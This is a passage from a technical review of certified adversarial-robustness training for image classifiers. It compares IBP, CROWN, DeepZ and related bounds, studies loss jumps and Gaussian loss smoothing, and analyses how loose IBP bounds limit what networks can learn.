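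In a larger network, CROWN's bound can jump when any ReLU's input interval [l, u] becomes symmetric (−l = u), and hBox's can jump when the lower end of any ReLU's interval reaches zero. *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* (Jovanović, 2022) illustrates the CROWN case with an interval from −5 to 8. If u shrinks to 5, the lower line switches from z to 0, and its value at z = −5 jumps from −5 to 0. Wide intervals can therefore cause large jumps in the final bound.

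IBP has no jumps because it uses only continuous operations. DeepZ has none either, although it has two kinds of switch. The first occurs when an unstable neuron becomes always on or always off. The slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l approaches 0, or 0 as u approaches 0, and in each case both DeepZ lines approach the neuron's exact function. The second occurs when a neuron's coefficient changes sign and the backward pass switches between the upper and lower lines. The coefficient is zero there, so the choice of line makes no difference.

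### Sensitivity as the degree of a function

DeepZ's loss is continuous, yet DeepZ still trains badly at ε = 0.3, so jumps cannot be the only explanation. Jovanović and colleagues therefore introduced sensitivity. They move all first-layer weights by a distance δ along the gradient, hold everything else fixed, and write the output bounds as functions of δ. Until a unit or a sign switches, each bound is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Sensitivity is the highest degree that either polynomial can reach.

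For IBP, the first layer's bounds are linear in δ. Later affine layers add and scale these bounds, and ReLUs either keep them or replace them with zero, so their degree in δ stays at 1. The degree is also 1 for hBox, whose bounds for an unstable unit contain no product of two quantities that depend on δ.

For DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of linear functions of δ. Multiplying it by the ReLU's input gives a fraction of degree 2. An affine layer of width M then adds M of these fractions. If their denominators all differ, putting them over a common denominator raises the degree to 2M.

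At the next ReLU, u and l are ratios of degree N = 2M. Their quotient u/(u − l) can have degree 2N, and multiplying by the input raises this to 3N. The following affine layer multiplies it by M again. Every further pair of a ReLU layer and an affine layer therefore multiplies the degree by 3M, and the final value is

2 · 3^B · M^(B+1), with B = ⌊L/2⌋ − 1

L counts affine and ReLU layers separately, so L = 5 describes a network with three affine layers and two ReLU layers between them. For CROWN-IBP, the slopes come from IBP's intervals and always have degree 1, so each ReLU adds only 1 to the degree. With M = 100, the degree grows as follows:

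| After layer | IBP and hBox | CROWN-IBP (β = 1) | DeepZ and CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Affine 2 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| ReLU 2 | 1 | 201 | 600 |
| Affine 3 (output) | 1 | 20,100 | 60,000 |

The fully connected network in the experiments has five affine layers, so L = 9 and B = 3. At a uniform width of 100, the formula gives 5.4 billion.

These values are upper bounds on a degree and do not count local minima. Balauca and colleagues call sensitivity a proxy for the number of local minima, but a high-degree function can be monotonic, and its terms may cancel or have negligible coefficients. Degree 1 does not guarantee an easy landscape either, because IBP's bound is only piecewise linear in δ, and a function made of many linear pieces can have many local minima. If all layers changed at once, IBP's bound would also be a polynomial, whose degree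 could equal the number of affine layers.

By the same definition, a ReLU network's output on one fixed attacked image has degree 1, because it changes piecewise linearly as the first layer changes. Sensitivity therefore separates DeepZ and CROWN from both IBP and adversarial training with a fixed attack, but it does not capture the changes when the attack moves to another input.

### Evidence from trained networks

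To show that these properties can make gradient descent fail, Jovanović and colleagues generated small random networks with one input and two hidden layers of ten units. They adjusted the first layer along its initial gradient to raise the lower bound on one output. In one network, CROWN's landscape had a higher peak than IBP's, but gradient descent crossed a jump and ended at a lower value than it did with IBP. In another, DeepZ's bound was tighter than IBP's along the whole line, but gradient descent got stuck at a poor local maximum. They chose the networks that best illustrated the problem from several they had drawn, so the examples show that such failures occur, but not how often.

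As the theory predicts, the bounds from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP had jumps on an MNIST network with standard training, while those from IBP and DeepZ had none. CROWN's bounds had the most.

They then looked for jumps during certified training. For each of 100 images, they evaluated the loss at 500 points on a line through the current weights, along the gradient. They counted a jump wherever the change in loss between two neighbouring points was more than ten times the change on either side, plus a small margin. hBox had many jumps at the start of training, when many ReLUs were changing between stable and unstable. CROWN had more later, because more of its ReLUs stayed unstable. The length of the line was proportional to the size of the gradient, which may inflate the count for methods with larger gradients.

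After training with hBox or CROWN, networks showed far fewer jumps but still performed poorly. Jovanović and colleagues infer that the jumps had harmed training earlier. The observation is consistent with that explanation, but also with the jumps having done little harm.

Their sensitivity curve for the same runs is less direct. They counted the ReLU layers that contained at least one unstable unit and put that number into the formula, rather than fitting a function to the loss. DeepZ's high values early in training therefore mean that it had unstable units in several layers, but they do not measure local minima or curvature.

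### Certified accuracy on four datasets

The main experiments also use FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. "FC" is the fully connected network and "Conv" is a convolutional one, which has an extra layer on CIFAR-10. All figures are certified accuracies in per cent.

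| Dataset and network | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP (β = 1) | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 74.0 | 57.0 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 |
| MNIST, Conv | 86.8 | 83.7 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| FashionMNIST, FC | 40.4 | 39.6 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 30.2 |
| FashionMNIST, Conv | 52.0 | 47.1 | 40.0 | 34.0 | 31.5 |
| SVHN, Conv | 28.9 | 23.6 | 27.5 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Conv | 29.0 | 20.0 | 24.3 | 22.8 | out of memory |

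IBP leads in every setting except the fully connected FashionMNIST network, where CROWN-IBP reaches 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. When Jovanović and colleagues repeated this IBP run with ten random seeds, the results ranged from 38.8% to 45.0%, with a mean of 41.5%.

IBP's lead on the fully connected MNIST network also shrinks when its results are averaged over seeds. Its 74.0% was the best of ten runs, and the mean was 70.7%, almost the same as CROWN-IBP's single result of 70.5%. On the convolutional MNIST network, the mean was 86.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the choice of seed doesn't explain the large gaps there.

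On CIFAR-10, IBP and CROWN-IBP trained for 3,200 epochs, while DeepZ and hBox trained for 240. The difference in updates was much smaller, about 312,000 against 240,000, because the batch sizes differed. DeepZ and hBox also used random projections to estimate their bounds on CIFAR-10, which could have hurt their results for reasons unrelated to continuity or sensitivity.

The paradox mostly disappears at smaller radii. On the fully connected MNIST network, DeepZ scores 92.5% to IBP's 89.5% at ε = 0.1 and 85.1% to 82.4% at ε = 0.2, but is almost ten points lower than IBP at ε = 0.3. The sensitivity formula does not contain ε, and DeepZ is continuous at every radius, so the two properties as defined cannot explain this reversal. Perhaps a high degree does more harm when more units are unstable, but capturing this effect would require a measure that depends on the number of unstable units in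 each layer.

### Adding jumps to IBP

Existing relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of jumps. Jovanović and colleagues therefore made two modified versions of IBP. The continuous version, LooseIBP-C, widens each interval [l, u] before a ReLU to [l − ω, u + ω]. The discontinuous version, LooseIBP-DC, widens the interval by an amount that grows from 0 to ω as the bound changes, then drops back to 0. This happens F times per unit change in the bound, so a larger F means more jumps.

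The added amount never exceeds ω, so the version with jumps is always tighter than the continuous one. If it still trains worse, looseness cannot be the reason. The table gives average certified accuracy over four seeds for the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3.

| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 73.4% | 45.4% |
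| Jumps, F = 1 | 85.8% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 78.3% | 73.8% |
| Jumps, F = 10 | 85.8% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 32.7% |
| Jumps, F = 100 | 86.1% | 82.0% | 79.9% | 68.0% | 20.1% |
| Jumps, F = 1,000 | 86.1% | 81.9% | 57.0% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

At ω = 1, the extra tightness helps more than a few jumps hurt, and accuracy rises from 80.0% to 81.8%. With 1,000 jumps per unit, accuracy falls to 57.0%, and its standard deviation across seeds is 12.9 points. An accuracy of 11.3% is again what a constant guess scores.

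At ω = 0.01, the jumps do no visible harm at any frequency, and even at ω = 0.5 the version with the most jumps matches the continuous one. The damage therefore depends on the size of the jumps as well as their number.

This experiment is the paper's best evidence that jumps can cause certified training to fail, but setting F to 1,000 makes the gradients much steeper as well as adding jumps. Between jumps, the modified bound changes 1 + ωF times as fast as the original, and the effect multiplies across ReLU layers. The construction is also more extreme than CROWN, which switches its lower line at only one point for each ReLU. The experiment does not show how much of CROWN's 16.6-point deficit comes from its jumps.

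### Attempts to repair the relaxations

If jumps and sensitivity cause the poor results, removing them should help. Jovanović and colleagues trained the two MNIST networks with 19 modified relaxations. None beat the reported IBP results, but several did much better than the relaxation they were based on.

| Relaxation | Change | FC | Conv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | – | 57.3% | 70.2% |
| CROWN-Soft | Switches gradually between the two lower lines | 65.5% | 73.0% |
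| CROWN-0 | Always uses 0 as the lower line for unstable units | 44.6% | 82.6% |
| CROWN-0-C | As CROWN-0, with l as the lower bound for always-on units | 72.4% | 85.2% |
| CROWN-1 | Always uses z as the lower line for unstable units | 28.0% | 61.8% |
| DeepZ | – | 64.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepZ-IBP | Takes intermediate bounds from IBP | 72.1% | 76.7% |
| IBP | – | 74.0% | 86.8% |

CROWN-Soft removes the jumps from CROWN and raises accuracy on both networks. Fixing the lower line at 0 or z does not remove the jumps. With CROWN-0, when a unit becomes always-on, its lower bound switches from 0 to the exact value z. CROWN-0-C removes this jump by replacing z with the constant l, which gives a looser but continuous bound.

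Both of CROWN-0-C's results fall within the range of IBP's ten seeds (65.0% to 74.0% on the fully connected network and 85.0% to 86.8% on the convolutional one). Its worst-case degree is still high because it uses CROWN's sloping upper line. A relaxation with high sensitivity can therefore train almost as well as IBP, which is evidence that high degree alone does not explain DeepZ's failure. DeepZ-IBP has a lower degree than DeepZ and higher accuracy, which suggests that degree does matter. But its intermediate bounds also change the relaxation in other ways, so the gain may not come from the lower degree.

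Removing both the jumps and the high sensitivity usually made the bounds so loose that the more favourable landscape did not help. Two variants of CROWN that are continuous and have degree 1 certified less than 19% on either network.

Jovanović considers it more promising to keep the existing relaxations and change how networks train with them. Balauca and colleagues later took this approach by smoothing the loss.

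### Other training settings and other verifiers

To check that the ranking did not depend on one training setup, Jovanović and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments with four other initialisations, a different weight penalty, doubled and halved learning rates, plain SGD instead of Adam, and 10%, 30% or 50% of the training data. Among the five pure relaxations, IBP came first in 19 of these 22 comparisons.

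The clearest exception was the fully connected network with a doubled learning rate, where CROWN-IBP reached 70.3% and IBP 61.1%. hBox was also narrowly the best on the convolutional network with 10% and 50% of the data. Under SGD, the fully connected network failed with every relaxation, and the best result was IBP's 23.8%.

hBox responded strongly to the learning rate. On the convolutional network, it reached 69.0% when the rate was doubled and 85.9% when it was halved, while IBP stayed between 85.7% and 86.8%. Smaller steps may help an optimiser avoid landing on the wrong side of a jump. CROWN, which also has jumps, showed no such pattern and stayed between 67.5% and 70.2%.

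A more serious limitation is that each network was trained and verified with the same relaxation. Low certified accuracy can mean that the network is vulnerable or that the relaxation cannot prove its robustness. Adversarial accuracy helps separate the two, because no verifier can certify an image for which PGD has found an adversarial example. If a network's accuracy under PGD is below the IBP network's certified accuracy, the IBP network will have the higher certified accuracy whichever verifier is used on the other.

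The rival method's accuracy under PGD is lower than IBP's certified accuracy in 15 of the 23 comparisons in the four-dataset table, including all five for CROWN. This holds for every rival on CIFAR-10, but narrowly. The best of them has 28.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 29.0% certified accuracy for IBP.

On the convolutional MNIST network, the comparison between DeepZ and IBP remains open. The DeepZ-trained network's robust accuracy lies between 74.0%, the share of images CROWN certifies, and 87.0%, its accuracy under PGD. The IBP-trained network's robust accuracy lies between 86.8% and 89.7%. An exact verifier could therefore reduce the 17-point gap to almost nothing.

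Jovanović and colleagues also trained the same convolutional network with PGD at ε = 0.3. It reached 91.0% accuracy under PGD, slightly more than any of the certified methods, but the best relaxation certified only 11.9%. They report that this run also needed a warm-up and a ramp-up to converge, so certified losses are not the only ones that need a gradual start.

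## Smoothing the loss so that tighter bounds can be trained

Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair tight relaxations and found that improving one property often harmed another. Balauca and colleagues left the relaxations unchanged and smoothed the loss instead. If a rough landscape is what stops tight bounds from training well, smoothing should let them outperform IBP. The experiments compare certified relaxations with one another, with and without smoothing. Some runs start from adversarially trained weights, but Balauca and colleagues did not measure the loss landscape of adversarial training. They use the name DeepPoly for the CROWN relaxation.

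### Averaging over nearby weights

Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss L at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + σz)]

Each coordinate of z is an independent standard normal number, so σ sets the typical change to a single weight. The bound at any given weights stays the same, and so does its tightness. The gradient of the average is

∇L_σ(θ) = E[z · L(θ + σz)] / σ

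This formula contains values of L but no derivatives of L, so the gradient exists even where L jumps.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper has three parts. If |L(θ)| grows no faster than a multiple of exp(|θ|^(2−δ)), for some δ between 0 and 2, then L_σ is continuous and has derivatives of every order. If the weights also stay within a bounded region, L_σ is Lipschitz continuous there. The third part is that smoothing lowers the sharpness of every local optimum. Sharpness here means the largest difference in loss between the optimum and any point in the largest region around it that has no other minimum. It measures how deep a minimum is, whereas Liu and colleagues measured curvature.

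The growth condition is mild because certified bounds grow roughly like a product of the weights in successive layers. The first two claims hold for any σ above zero, but they are of little practical use when σ is tiny. For a loss between 0 and B, the gradient formula allows a slope of up to about 0.4B/σ, so smoothing can turn a jump into an extremely steep slope.

The proof of the third claim covers less than the theorem states. It omits the loss outside the region around the minimum because a small enough σ makes its effect negligible. It therefore doesn't cover smoothing strong enough to merge neighbouring minima, which is the kind that would free an optimiser stuck in one of them.

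### Too little and too much smoothing

Balauca and colleagues illustrate the choice of σ with the earlier example, CROWN's lower bound on ReLU(x + w) + 1, which equals 1 when w ≤ 0 and w when w > 0. They treat this bound as a loss to minimise, although real training would raise it. Gradient descent from w = 0.3 moves left as the loss falls towards 0, then steps over the jump at w = 0 to where the loss is 1, and stops because the slope there is zero.

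For this function we can work out the slope of the smoothed loss exactly:

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The first term is the average slope at the perturbed weights. The second term comes from the jump and pushes w to the right, away from the jump. The smoothed loss has its minimum where the two terms cancel.

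| σ | Minimum of the smoothed loss | Original loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | w = 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | w = 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | w = 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | w = −0.30 | 1 |

Gradient descent can settle on the good side of the jump when σ = 0.1, but the minimum moves to the bad side when σ = 1. The smallest σ puts the minimum in the best place, but it also makes the smoothed slope about −39 at w = 0, so a learning rate that suits the rest of the function moves w far past the minimum.

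They also plotted the IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN losses of a PGD-trained CNN3, a network with two convolutional layers and an output layer. They evaluated each loss along the direction of CROWN's gradient and divided it by its value at the unchanged weights. This comparison is cleaner than that of Lee and colleagues, who measured each loss along its own training path, because it evaluates all three losses at the same weights. The CROWN and CROWN-IBP losses were rough and had jumps, while the IBP loss was smooth. Smoothing with σ = 10⁻⁶ barely changed a poor local minimum in the CROWN loss, but σ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it. At σ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the curves were almost flat.

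Those plots are a poor guide to choosing σ for training. In a separate 50-epoch training test, values between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² worked best, although the plots suggest that even 5 × 10⁻⁴ is too large. A loss that looks flat along a short line may still slope over the longer distances that the weights move during training.

### Two ways to estimate the gradient

Nobody can compute the average over all random changes exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways.

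Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), an algorithm from reinforcement learning, uses only loss values. It draws a random z, evaluates the loss at θ + σz and θ − σz, and multiplies z by the difference. The average of these products over many pairs, divided by 2σ, estimates the gradient of L_σ. The estimate is correct on average even when the loss jumps. PGPE also adjusts σ during training.

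The main experiments use a population of 256 evaluations per update, in 128 pairs. The estimated gradient therefore combines 128 random directions, but CNN3 has about 6,800 weights on CIFAR-10. A random 128-dimensional subspace contains, on average, only about a seventh of a gradient's length, so the estimate is noisy and training is slow.

Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) computes ordinary gradients at several perturbed weights and averages them. Two samples are enough for the experiments, and their average can point in any direction. But an ordinary gradient contains no information about a jump. In the toy example, RGS estimates only the first term, Φ(w/σ), which is never negative, so it moves w left over the jump for any value of σ.

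Balauca and colleagues acknowledge this. When a loss is the sum of a continuous function and a step function, RGS minimises only the continuous part, which works only if the two functions have minima in similar places. With more than one weight, the loss may not split this way, and the result can depend on the path training takes. Theorem 3.1 therefore describes the loss that PGPE minimises but not, in general, what RGS does on CROWN's loss.

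Reinforcement learning has the same trade-off. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that discontinuities bias the gradients taken through a simulator, while estimates from values alone are unbiased but often noisier. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), finds that in practical robotics tasks, controlling the noise often matters more than removing the bias. That would fit the results below, where RGS usually does at least as well as PGPE even though its theory is weaker.

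### Small networks

Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, MN-BaB, whereas Jovanović and colleagues had certified each one with the relaxation used to train it. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent for CNN3. "Gradient" means ordinary training by backpropagation.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN-IBP, gradient | CROWN-IBP, PGPE | CROWN, gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
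|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 74.00 | 70.55 | 71.95 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 34.09 | 35.75 | 37.51 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 21.75 | 22.66 | 21.40 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

IBP has the highest certified accuracy in every row when training uses ordinary gradients, and CROWN has the highest when it uses PGPE. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with PGPE also beats IBP with ordinary gradients by 1.3 points, and its clean accuracy is higher, at 54.17% compared with 48.05%. CROWN with PGPE does not beat ordinary IBP at the two larger radii. At 8/255, PGPE lowers CROWN's certified accuracy to 22.19%, which is 3.5 points below ordinary IBP.

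The change in ranking is weaker evidence for the landscape explanation than it looks, because much of it comes from IBP getting worse. At 2/255, IBP leads CROWN by 1.0 point under ordinary gradients and trails it by 4.9 under PGPE, because CROWN improves by 2.2 points and IBP declines by 3.6. At 8/255, the change in their relative performance comes entirely from IBP's decline. CROWN's gain makes up most of the change only on MNIST at 0.3, where it is 7.6 points.

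IBP's loss is already continuous, so it has less to gain from smoothing. PGPE also slows training because its gradients are low-dimensional. PGPE training starts from a network trained with PGD, which usually has very wide IBP intervals, while CROWN's bounds on such a network are tighter. At the two smaller radii, the PGPE runs also have no ramp-up, so IBP training starts at the full radius with those wide intervals.

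The adversarially trained start raises another doubt. When Balauca and colleagues varied the population size for CROWN on MNIST, they also certified the starting network:

| Population size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 97.14% | 94.02% | – |
| 64 | 97.22% | 94.07% | 88 |
| 256 | 97.30% | 94.19% | 304 |
| 1,024 | 97.43% | 94.50% | 1,192 |

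In this test, the network had almost all of its certified accuracy before certified training began. PGPE added 0.2 points at the population size used in the main experiments and 0.5 at four times that size. The settings must differ from those of the main table, where the same combination reached 91.53% at ε = 0.1. The main table gives no certified accuracy for its starting networks, so we cannot tell how much of CROWN's score there came from adversarial training. Much of it could well have, because a complete verifier can check a network as small as CNN3 without special training.

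RGS allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same initialisation, schedule and other settings as ordinary certified training, which removes the effects of the adversarial start and the missing ramp-up. On MNIST at 0.1, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 90.04% to 91.88% and CROWN-IBP's from 88.76% to 90.71%, and it lowered IBP's from 91.23% to 90.46%. CROWN therefore moved from 1.19 points behind IBP to 1.42 points ahead, this time mostly because its own accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached 41.14%, 4.4 points above CROWN with ordinary gradients and 2.2 above CROWN with PGPE.

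This result supports the idea that training on CROWN's loss had missed better weights, but it is weaker evidence about which property of the landscape was responsible. RGS cannot account for jumps, so its success suggests either that jumps were not the main obstacle or that the continuous part of the loss led to good weights anyway. Weight noise can also act as a regulariser, much as EntropySGD reduced overfitting in adversarial training. IBP did slightly worse with RGS, which is evidence against a benefit shared by every method, but that comparison covers only one small network at one radius.

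PGPE did better than RGS on an even smaller network, CNN3-tiny, which has about 1,100 weights. On MNIST at 0.1, CROWN reached 68.47% certified accuracy with ordinary gradients, 82.66% with RGS and 85.00% with PGPE, compared with 82.46% for ordinary IBP. Balauca and colleagues suggest that PGPE does better here because 128 directions cover more of a small weight space.

They also used PGPE to train this network with α-CROWN, which tightens the bound by adjusting the slopes of CROWN's lower lines for each input. Certified accuracy rose only from 85.00% to 85.15%, a gain of 15 test images. They call α-CROWN non-differentiable and say that only PGPE makes this run possible. But their version sets each slope to 0 or 1 in a single step, and Lee and colleagues had already used ordinary gradients to train networks on a bound with nearly the same step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier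 alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verified control systems, lists differentiability with respect to the weights as a practical advantage of this family of bounds. The slopes can still switch abruptly as the weights change, so such a bound may have jumps, but an optimiser can compute a gradient between them.

### Deeper networks at small radii

PGPE requires too much computation for larger networks, so Balauca and colleagues used RGS on CNN5, which has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and on CNN5-L, a wider version. They compared RGS with several methods, including MTL-IBP, which mixes the PGD and IBP losses. CNN7 is even larger, and its results come from the benchmark by Mao and colleagues. All figures are certified accuracies in per cent.

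| Dataset and radius | Network (weights) | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5 (281,000) | 45.36 | 53.81 | 53.16 | 54.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5-L (1.25 million) | – | 56.36 | – | 59.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 (17.2 million) | 55.99 | 63.24 | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5 (166,000) | 95.82 | 96.25 | 95.95 | 97.15 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5-L (1.25 million) | – | 97.17 | – | 97.61 |
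| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN5 (1.17 million) | 13.92 | 18.07 | – | 19.73 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 (17.3 million) | 19.82 | 27.73 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, CROWN beats IBP by 7.8 points on CNN5 without smoothing, so the paradox that smoothing was meant to overcome doesn't occur there. The paradox also mostly disappeared at small radii in the experiments by Lee, Jovanović and their colleagues. Smoothing adds another 1.8 points, which moves CROWN from just below MTL-IBP to just above it. On MNIST, smoothing adds 1.2 points, nearly all of CROWN's lead over IBP.

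Comparing CNN3 with CNN5 also suggests that tightness matters more in deeper networks, as Balauca and colleagues expected. Certified accuracy at 2/255 is higher on CNN5, the larger network, by 7.7 points with IBP and by 16.4 with unsmoothed CROWN. The networks differ in width as well as depth, so depth may not fully explain the larger gain with CROWN.

On CNN5-L, CROWN with RGS leads MTL-IBP by 3.0 points. Without a run of unsmoothed CROWN, we can't tell how much of this lead comes from smoothing and how much from the tighter bound. Balauca and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP and the other rivals extensively on these networks and reported only their best results, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the lead. They did not try smoothing on MTL-IBP, which would have shown whether RGS helps in general.

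CNN5-L with smoothed CROWN also beats CNN7 with IBP by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, with about a fourteenth as many weights, but it is 3.9 points behind CNN7 with MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues could not run smoothed CROWN on CNN7 because CROWN's bounds already take too much computation on that network.

### Large radii and a better start

At the larger radii, CROWN with RGS does worse than IBP on CNN5 unless it starts from a network already trained with IBP. The table gives certified accuracies.

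| Training of CNN5 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 87.71% | 29.12% |
| MTL-IBP | 88.68% | 29.62% |
| CROWN with RGS, usual start | 87.04% | 25.25% |
| CROWN with RGS, from the IBP network | 88.69% | 29.25% |

Balauca and colleagues suspect that the poor results from the usual starting point are due to too little regularisation. They think a large ε makes many more ReLUs unstable and certification much harder, and that IBP restricts the network enough to prevent this while CROWN does not.

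Difficulty in certifying the finished network cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result. With the usual start, adversarial accuracy was 25.93%, only 0.7 points above certified accuracy. The verifier had reached a definite answer on nearly every image, and the network was vulnerable on most of them. Even with a perfect verifier, its certified accuracy would have been more than three points below IBP's. If too little regularisation is the cause, it must have harmed the network during training.

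The last two rows use the same architecture and the same kind of training loss, but they differ by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10. Weights with higher certified accuracy therefore existed, and smoothed training did not reach them from its usual starting point. This looks like an optimiser failure that smoothing did not fix, although, as with hBox, only comparing the training losses could confirm it.

Smoothed CROWN training raised the IBP network's certified accuracy by only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.98 on MNIST. The extra epochs may explain part of these gains, since no control run continued with IBP for as long. So the case for smoothing is strongest at small radii, where tight bounds were already competitive.

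### What smoothing costs

PGPE repeats the bound computation 256 times per update. For CROWN on CNN3 with CIFAR-10, this takes 5.6 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 840 for the full 150 epochs, to train fewer than 7,000 weights. On CNN5, Balauca and colleagues estimate 48 GPU-hours per epoch. RGS takes 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 for 160 epochs.

With the same type of GPU, network and dataset, IBP training takes one hour, PGD training an hour and a half, and MTL-IBP just over three hours. RGS with CROWN takes about 110 times as much computation as MTL-IBP for a gain of 1.1 points in certified accuracy. Most of that computation comes from CROWN, since averaging two gradients only doubles it. CROWN without smoothing therefore had half as much computation, and training it for twice as long would have made a useful control.

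If the only goal is high certified accuracy, enlarging the network takes less computation than training with tighter bounds. MTL-IBP reaches 63.24% on CNN7, well above the best smoothed result of 59.34%. Tighter training bounds may still be worth the extra computation when the network must be small, as in aircraft control or embedded medical devices. Balauca and colleagues suggest these uses for PGPE with the most computationally demanding bounds.

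### Later work

Balauca and colleagues published the final version of their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Independent replications are hard to find. Kaulen and colleagues tuned and compared several certified training methods in 2026, covering IBP, CROWN-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR (which applies IBP to a smaller region around an attack), but not Gaussian loss smoothing.

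Other researchers have tried different ways to use tighter bounds. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) encloses a network's outputs in zonotopes, the shapes DeepZ uses, and trains with a set of gradients instead of a single one. The control tutorial describes training directly on α,β-CROWN bounds and splitting the input region wherever the bound is too loose. Splitting tightens the bound without smoothing the loss. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) analysed relaxations that bound several neurons jointly and named training methods for them as future work. PGPE could in principle train on such bounds, since it needs only loss values, but the computation required would restrict it to very small networks.

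The leading methods for large ReLU networks still train on IBP bounds. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) cites the smoothing work as an attempt to overcome the optimisation problems of tight relaxations, but builds on IBP-based losses. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, his CNN-7 networks reached an average certified accuracy of 63.21% with MTL-IBP and 64.43% with his own method, which mixes attack outputs with IBP bounds and also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one.

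## Loose bounds as a limit on what the network can learn

The leading methods still use IBP bounds, which may also limit accuracy in a way that a better optimiser would not fix. These bounds penalise some networks that are robust, as the toy network with weight a showed. If this explanation is right, certified training loses accuracy because its objective favours networks of a restricted form.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case for this explanation. It compares certified methods directly with adversarial training, but it measures the tightness of IBP's bounds on the trained networks, not the smoothness of the losses.

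### Tightness as a ratio

Their measure of tightness is the width of the smallest interval containing an output's true values, divided by the width of the interval IBP computes. A value of 1 means IBP is exact. In the toy network with a = 1, the true margin ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and IBP's interval from −0.3 to 0.9, so the tightness is one third. With a = 0, the tightness is 1.

Mao and colleagues first study deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the two radii are

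exact radius = |W₂W₁|ε

IBP radius = |W₂||W₁|ε

where ε is a vector with the perturbation radius in every coordinate. Each entry of W₂W₁ adds up the paths from one input to one output, one path for each hidden unit. Only the exact radius lets positive and negative paths cancel.

With random weights and d hidden units, the sum of absolute values grows in proportion to d, but the signed sum typically grows only like √d. For large d, the ratio of the expected radii is therefore about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 hidden units. The ratio shrinks exponentially with depth. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has width d, it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With seven layers and a narrowest width of 500, the ratio is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so IBP's intervals are on average more than 5,000 times too wide.

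Rescaling the weights does not help, because it changes both radii by the same factor. Shi and colleagues' initialisation keeps the intervals from growing but leaves them just as loose relative to the true range. ReLUs help slightly because they switch off about half the hidden units at initialisation, which raises the ratio by a factor of √2 in a wide two-layer network.

### What an exact network gives up

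IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs. Mao and colleagues show that when this condition holds and all the weights are nonzero, the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine all the others. A network with ten inputs and ten outputs therefore has only 19 free signs out of 100.

Each hidden unit has a sign for each input and a sign for each output, and the sign of a path through the unit is the product of the two. Every row of W₂W₁ must therefore have the same pattern of signs or its exact opposite. If raising one pixel increases the scores for both "cat" and "dog", no other pixel can increase one score and decrease the other. This makes it difficult to tell several classes apart.

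The restriction depends heavily on the condition that no weight is zero. If W₁ is the identity matrix, IBP is exact for any W₂, so a two-layer network can represent any linear function with exact bounds. But this requires as many hidden units as inputs. The restriction is therefore most severe in narrow or densely connected networks.

Another theorem in the paper shows how a narrow layer can widen the output intervals. Suppose that the data have many coordinates but vary in only k directions, and that a linear network compresses them to k numbers and then reconstructs them perfectly. For randomly oriented data with k = 100, IBP's output intervals are still about 64 times as wide as its input intervals, and even the smallest possible output intervals are about 8 times as wide. A network that never compresses the data can avoid this growth.

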